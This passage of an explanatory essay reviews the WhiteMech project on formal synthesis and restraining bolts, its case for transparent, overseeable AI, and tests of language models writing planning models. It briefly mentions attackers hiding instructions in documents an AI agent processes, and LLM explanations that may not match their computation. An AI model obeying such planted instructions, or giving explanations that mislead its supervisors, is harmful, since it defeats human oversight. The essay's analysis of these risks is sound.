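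The rule also depends on accurate sensors. The paper suggests estimating ages with a commercial face-recognition service. If the service mistakes Ben for an adult, the bolt will treat serving him a beer as compliant. The authority could reduce this risk by requiring confirmation of a guest's age before alcohol is served, so that guests whose age is in doubt get a soft drink. Synthesis and filters have the same weakness, because they also need someone or something to supply the guest's age.

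A restraining bolt is therefore only partly white-box. People can read the rule and its DFA, but the learned policy may remain opaque. De Giacomo and colleagues note that formally checking the policy would require a model of how the agent's actions affect the bolt's facts, which the bolt was designed to work without.

### Learning a rule from examples

People can sometimes carry out a task or recognise a good performance without being able to write down the rule. *Imitation Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues, 2020) addresses this case by constructing the bolt from examples. An expert agent acts in the environment and labels its runs as good or bad, while the bolt's sensors record the relevant facts. The L* algorithm then finds a DFA that accepts the good runs and rejects the bad ones. This DFA becomes the bolt for another agent.

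The expert and the learner can have different abilities. In Breakout the expert could shoot, but the learner had only the ball. In Minecraft the expert could jump straight to any resource, while the learner had to walk. To check the results, the researchers began with a known rule, used it to label the expert's runs, and later tested the learner against it. The learner acquired the intended behaviour in all three games. WhiteMech's *Transfer Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts* notes that the learned DFA is typically close to the original rule but not identical. This may be good enough for a game, but a legal rule needs more care because the examples might omit a case in which the two differ. A lawyer and an engineer could at least inspect the DFA together before anyone used it.

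### Duties and rights

The group also studied requirements that leave the machine a choice. In *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights*, Zhu and De Giacomo (2022) call a mandatory task a duty and an optional one a right, without giving "right" a moral or legal meaning. The machine's strategy must keep the option of carrying out a right open throughout.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a circular hallway with a charging station near the entrance. The robot has a duty to clean Room A and leave it, and a right to charge its battery fully. Both directions lead to Room A, but only the one past the charging station leaves enough power to reach the station afterwards. Standard synthesis could choose either direction. When synthesis also accounts for the right to charge, the robot must go past the station, even if it never decides to charge.

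The robot's strategy must fulfil the duty, and after every possible history some strategy must exist that fulfils both the duty and the right. To ensure this, the software computes the set of states from which the robot can achieve both, and keeps the robot inside that set while it works on the duty. Zhu and De Giacomo prove that the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, like ordinary LTLf synthesis.

New duties and rights can arise during execution. If the owner adds Room B, cleaning both rooms in the obvious order may leave too little power to reach the charger, so the software must look for a strategy that also protects the right. Zhu and De Giacomo left to future work how their approach relates to deontic logic, the formal study of obligation and permission.

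### Regulations that change

According to CORDIS, WhiteMech's machines were to follow regulations and conventions "that evolve over time". Incremental synthesis comes closest to this, because it can add a goal during a job, and a new norm could be added in the same way. But the method applies new goals only from the present onward, which is a problem for norms about the past. If a hospital adopts the consent rule at noon, the robot will treat a patient who consented at ten as not having consented. The software could replay the morning's trace through the new rule's DFA, provided that the sensors were already recording consent.

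A learning agent normally needs a new DFA and more training for each new rule. Much of the progress on this problem came from researchers at TU Wien. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) adapted the bolt to social, legal and ethical norms by penalising violations instead of rewarding compliance. This version could handle exceptions and obligations that arise only after the agent has broken another rule. But it still required retraining after each change, and people had to find suitable penalties by trial and error.

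The following year, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan treated each norm as a separate objective in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*. Their ordered bolts calculate the penalties, let some norms take priority over others and allow the norms to be changed. They proved that an agent that behaves optimally minimises violations over time when the norms do not conflict (AIhub, 2025).

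Work on LTLf rules for learned policies also continues at Sapienza. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) applies these rules to policies that generate actions in sequence, as a language model generates words. Sapienza's national PhD programme in AI supported the paper. *Do It for HER* (2026) specifies rewards in first-order temporal logic, which can also describe objects and the relations between them.

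WhiteMech partly met its promise. It produced ways to add requirements and an efficient logic for norms about the past, but its demonstrations used games, simulated parties and invented tasks rather than real regulations. When a regulation changes, someone still has to translate the new text into a formula and settle questions such as whether a nod counts as consent.

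## De Giacomo's case for transparent AI, and how well it holds

De Giacomo has argued since he won the grant that a machine free to choose its own behaviour must be transparent and that people must oversee it, and WhiteMech's methods support this argument. On the day of the award, D'Alessandro (2019), in *Intelligenza artificiale, due italiani tra i ricercatori premiati dall'European Research Council*, quoted him as saying that giving AI so much power makes it a priority for algorithms to be transparent about their decisions. In the abstract of a lecture on 4 June 2019, De Giacomo wrote that the ability to deliberate "carries significant risks". He wanted people to be able to query and analyse such systems and get explanations in human terms. That year's keynote had the same abstract.

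The lecture abstract refers to balancing power with trust, while the grant summary, reprinted in CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, refers to balancing it with safety. These aims differ, since people may trust a dangerous machine or refuse to use a safe one. Sapienza University's *Artificial Intelligence, Active Matter and Seismic Precursors* (2019) also focuses on safety and presents transparency as a way to reduce risk. De Giacomo's criticism of generative AI came later, in the CORDIS article on the project's results.

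Together, these statements form an argument in six steps:

1. Designers cannot foresee every situation a machine will meet.
2. The machine must therefore work out its own behaviour.
3. This power carries risks.
4. The risks are acceptable only if people can analyse and question the behaviour.
5. Generative AI does not allow this.
6. Reasoning from an explicit model does.

De Giacomo makes these points in different places and doesn't specify the risks. His statements are about machines that plan for themselves and contain no forecast about AI as a whole.

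### Whether machines need to plan for themselves

Designers can't write down a response to every event, but they still have to decide which events the model should include. In the slides *On the Power of LTLf in Assured Autonomy*, Zhu (2023) quotes a newspaper column's argument that resilience requires "thinking hard in advance about what could go wrong", and lists modeling such contingencies as an open challenge.

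A machine with no prepared response to a problem can sometimes stop and call a person instead of inventing a response. In a factory this loses production time, which may be acceptable. A spacecraft near Mars cannot get help as quickly, because a radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach it. The case for self-programming is strongest where help is slow or stopping is dangerous.

De Giacomo has since co-written a manifesto, *Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026), that treats the choice between acting and asking a person as a research problem. It suggests that software agents could return control to a person when their confidence falls below a threshold.

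The risks exist even if the software makes no mistakes. Suppose a factory owner asks for a strategy under which no accepted order is ever late. Refusing every order satisfies this requirement, and the software could prove that it does. The owner can add a requirement to accept orders, but only after noticing the problem. This supports De Giacomo's demand that people be able to inspect the machine's planned actions.

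### Whether oversight needs explanations

De Giacomo's demand for analysis is more convincing for self-programming machines than for, say, a program that sorts photographs. People often accept something they cannot explain if tests show that it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. But tests are most informative when later use resembles the test conditions, and a self-programming machine is meant for situations that nobody tested.

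Analysis also takes time. In his factory example, the software draws up a new plan while production continues. If a supervisor has to approve the plan, production may have to wait. If approval isn't required, the supervisor may learn of a bad plan only after the machines have carried it out.

One way around this is for people to approve the rules in advance and for the software to prove that each new plan obeys them. The 2026 manifesto calls such a set of rules a frame, and the freedom to act within it "framed autonomy". In one of its examples, an agent must reject student assignments that arrive after a deadline. An organisation could require the agent to look up the student, record the details and send an email, in that order. Or it could just forbid the agent to delete a rejected assignment without informing the student. The agent could then choose whether to send the email or update the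 database first.

In his 2019 statements, De Giacomo wanted explanations so that people could oversee machines. The manifesto by Calvanese and colleagues adds the aim of reducing human intervention, for example by letting one agent correct another without involving a person. *XABPs* (Fettke, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) lists further reasons, including easier debugging, accountability and regulatory compliance. These purposes can conflict, since an explanation that persuades a supervisor to stop checking may save time but weakens oversight.

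### Whether generative AI is a black box

De Giacomo is largely right that people cannot tell why a generative model makes a particular decision. Engineers can read every number in a neural network, but the numbers do not form readable rules, and researchers have worked out only parts of what large models compute. A language model can generate an explanation of its decision, but the explanation comes from the same network and may not match the computation behind the decision.

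De Giacomo also claims that this opacity restrains adoption in safety-critical systems, which is harder to assess. According to the same CORDIS article, generative AI is already widely used in fields including medicine. This wide use does not refute him, because some of it, such as drafting letters, is not safety-critical. But it shows that organisations will adopt an opaque system if they find it useful enough.

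De Giacomo also sees promise in large language models (LLMs). In May 2025 he helped organise a seminar on autonomous business processes at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. The seminar's report, *AUTOBIZ*, by De Giacomo, Dumas and colleagues, includes an abstract of his talk, in which he credits LLM-based agents with strong potential for "open-endedness" and "common sense". The AI pioneer John McCarthy had proposed programs with common sense in 1959.

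The black-box complaint also applies less to a model's output than to the model itself. An engineer can check each step of a plan that a language model writes in a formal notation, even if nobody knows why the model chose that plan. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (2026) automates this check. A language model proposes strategies for systems with several agents, and a model checker, a program that tests a system against a logical formula, accepts only those that meet the specification. With an open-weight model of 32 billion parameters, the method worked for small and medium-sized systems. For larger ones, it was limited by how much text the model could take in and by graphics-card memory.

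### Three meanings of "explainable"

An explicit model makes a machine explainable in some ways more than others. People might want to read the machine's rules, prove facts about its behaviour, or ask why it did something and understand the answer.

WhiteMech does well on readable rules and proof because its specifications are written in advance and its winning strategies come with guarantees. Zhu describes synthesis as mechanically translating specifications that people can understand into a program known to meet them. But that program may be much harder to understand than the specifications.

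For the plant with 20 machines, a strategy with a separate entry for each of the million or so states of repair would take 12 days to read nonstop at one entry per second. Even a few thousand entries would be too many for a supervisor to follow as a whole.

Single decisions are easier to explain. The synthesis algorithm works backwards from success, adding states in rounds, and the software can record the round *k* in which each state was added. If someone asks why the machine chose an action, the software can report that the strategy will finish the task from the current state in at most *k* steps, whatever happens. This explanation is as short for a strategy with a million states as for one with four.

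A supervisor may also ask why the machine did not use the other robot. If that choice would have lost the guarantee, the software can show how the environment could then have blocked the task. Often, though, both choices would have worked and the algorithm picked one for no particular reason, which a supervisor may find an unsatisfying answer. With a best-effort strategy, the software may be able to report only that success is still possible.

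Experiments are needed to show whether people find such answers useful. WhiteMech's tests of its synthesis tools measured speed and the number of problems solved, not how well people understood the strategies. At the Dagstuhl seminar, Fabiana Fournier of IBM presented a study in which 50 people judged a language model's explanations of business decisions. When the model received more kinds of information about the process, people found its explanations more faithful, but sometimes harder to interpret. Explanations of synthesised strategies could face the same trade-off.

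An explicit model does help to distinguish what caused an event from what merely came before it. De Giacomo and colleagues include an example from Lior Limonad, also of IBM, in which a bank decides on a mortgage application, informs the customer and then archives the file. Someone reading a log of these events might conclude that informing the customer led to the archiving, when both followed from the decision. A model that lists what each action requires would show this, provided the modellers got the requirements right.

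### Guarantees and the real world

As with the snapped drill bit, a guarantee covers only what the model describes. Zhu acknowledges this limit in the slides and lists several ways to make strategies more resilient. These include best-effort strategies, maximally permissive strategies, and research on an agent with a "trembling hand", which sometimes performs a different action from the one it intended. But these methods still need a description of what might go wrong.

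The task can also be wrong or hard to write down. In an example from the Dagstuhl report, a retailer's agent sends a customer up to three proposals for an order and may add a gift if some items are unavailable. LTLf can easily express the rule that under-age customers must not be given wine as a gift. The rule that an item's price must not rise in later proposals is harder to verify because the software has to compare prices over time.

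The machine's knowledge of its surroundings is another weak point. CORDIS credits advances in vision and language understanding with transforming the devices that WhiteMech studied, and those abilities mostly come from machine learning. In the retail example, software first turns a customer's written wish list into a formal order. If it misses the "no" in "no peanuts", every later step can be provably correct and the customer will still receive peanuts. An explanation of the plan would correctly show that the order included peanuts, but not why the software misread the list.

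Planning methods can allow for an unreliable sensor if someone describes how it may fail, but deliberate deception is harder to allow for. The 2026 manifesto warns that attackers can hide instructions in documents that an AI agent has to process, and that detailed explanations may reveal confidential data to outsiders.

### From research to practice

WhiteMech was a basic science project, and most of the evidence for its influence is academic. In the CORDIS article, De Giacomo says that it has attracted interest in smart factories, robotics, business process management and digital twins, which are software replicas of physical systems. He points to the number of citations as "a clear witness of this interest", but citations are evidence of use by other researchers and don't establish that any factory runs the software.

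The project's final report says that selected tools "are transferred to actual applications", from business processes to manufacturing, but it names no company or product. The CORDIS article says the team will next move from the laboratory to real-world applications. A call for PhD students, partly funded by WhiteMech and posted on the website of CAV, a conference on computer-aided verification, offered the chance to experiment in industrial facilities or with the bank JPMorgan. These sources are evidence that trials were planned, but not that the tools are in routine use.

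The project had a clearer effect on research agendas. According to CORDIS, its work on combining reasoning with learning, including restraining bolts, "deeply influenced" the proposal for TAILOR, a European research network on trustworthy AI. One of TAILOR's work packages, "Deciding and Learning How to Act", is based on these ideas. CORDIS also reports that the project significantly influenced a 2023 manifesto on AI-augmented business process management. De Giacomo co-wrote the manifesto, so some of that influence came from him bringing his own ideas to a neighbouring field.

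The 2026 manifesto extends that programme to autonomous agents. It has 18 authors, including researchers at IBM, SAP and Meta, and was published in *Information Systems*, according to the University of Oxford. Besides framed autonomy and explainability, it calls for agents that can turn conversations into actions and modify their own behaviour. It argues that LLMs alone are not enough for "truly intelligent" business process systems, and that agents need frames written in symbols. But it deliberately leaves open how to build them.

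In *Autonomy in Business Process Execution*, a shorter position paper from 2025, Calvanese, De Giacomo and colleagues are more specific about the link to synthesis. They argue that agents of every kind must be able to synthesise strategies that guarantee compliance with their frames, and they call for algorithms that do this and for demonstrations in real business systems. The 2026 manifesto repeats both requests, which suggests that the demonstrations were still lacking.

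### Letting generative AI write the model

De Giacomo proposes letting generative AI write the model and WhiteMech's techniques compute the behaviour. People could then read the model, even if they could not tell how the AI arrived at it.

Most recent tests of the idea use PDDL, a standard language for describing planning problems. In the easiest version, the language model is given an existing description of the world and only has to translate a goal. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested this with informal goals written by video game testers. All six language models translated more than 92% of the goals correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. Some failures came from ambiguous wording and others from limits in how the planning model represented the game. Even at 96%, one goal in 25 is wrong, and a planner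 would process it like any other goal.

Writing the whole model leaves more room for error. *PDDLCoder* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 23 planning domains in which a language model writes both the general rules and the particular problem from a plain-language description. A planner then computes a plan, which the benchmark tests in a simulated environment. It does not test whether the generated model is equivalent to the original, partly because the descriptions allow several valid models. This matters for a guarantee because a model that omits the possibility of drill bits snapping may still produce plans that pass every test in which no bit snaps.

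Feedback can remove some errors. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) uses feedback from a planner to improve the generated descriptions, and reports substantially more successful plans across thirteen domains. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) also uses known plans and landmarks (facts that every successful plan must make true at some point). A planner can easily expose a model in which no plan exists, but a consistent but false model is harder to catch unless a known plan or landmark contradicts it.

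Temporal logic presents the same difficulty. *LTLGuard* (2026) tested four small language models on translating sentences into LTL. Without extra help, the best of them wrote grammatically valid formulas in 95.7% of cases, but only 68.5% had the intended meaning. Giving the models relevant examples and forcing their output to follow LTL's grammar improved the results. A synthesis tool will reject an invalid formula but accept a valid one with the wrong meaning and compute a strategy for it.

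De Giacomo's working group at Dagstuhl considered it more important to make language-model agents obey frames than to have language models write the frames. That priority looks sensible as language models get better at planning. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) and *Natural Synthesis* (2026) both challenge the idea that generative AI should write only the model. *Natural Synthesis* reports that large reasoning models outperform reactive synthesis tools.

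Generative AI could also propose the strategy, leaving a formal tool to check it. This would preserve the guarantee, because the proof does not depend on how the strategy was found. Checking a strategy is also usually much easier than finding one. Synthesis would still have an advantage when no winning strategy exists, because it can prove that the task cannot be guaranteed. A language model's failure to find a strategy does not prove this. To match synthesis, the model would have to describe how the environment can always block the task, in a form that the checker can verify.
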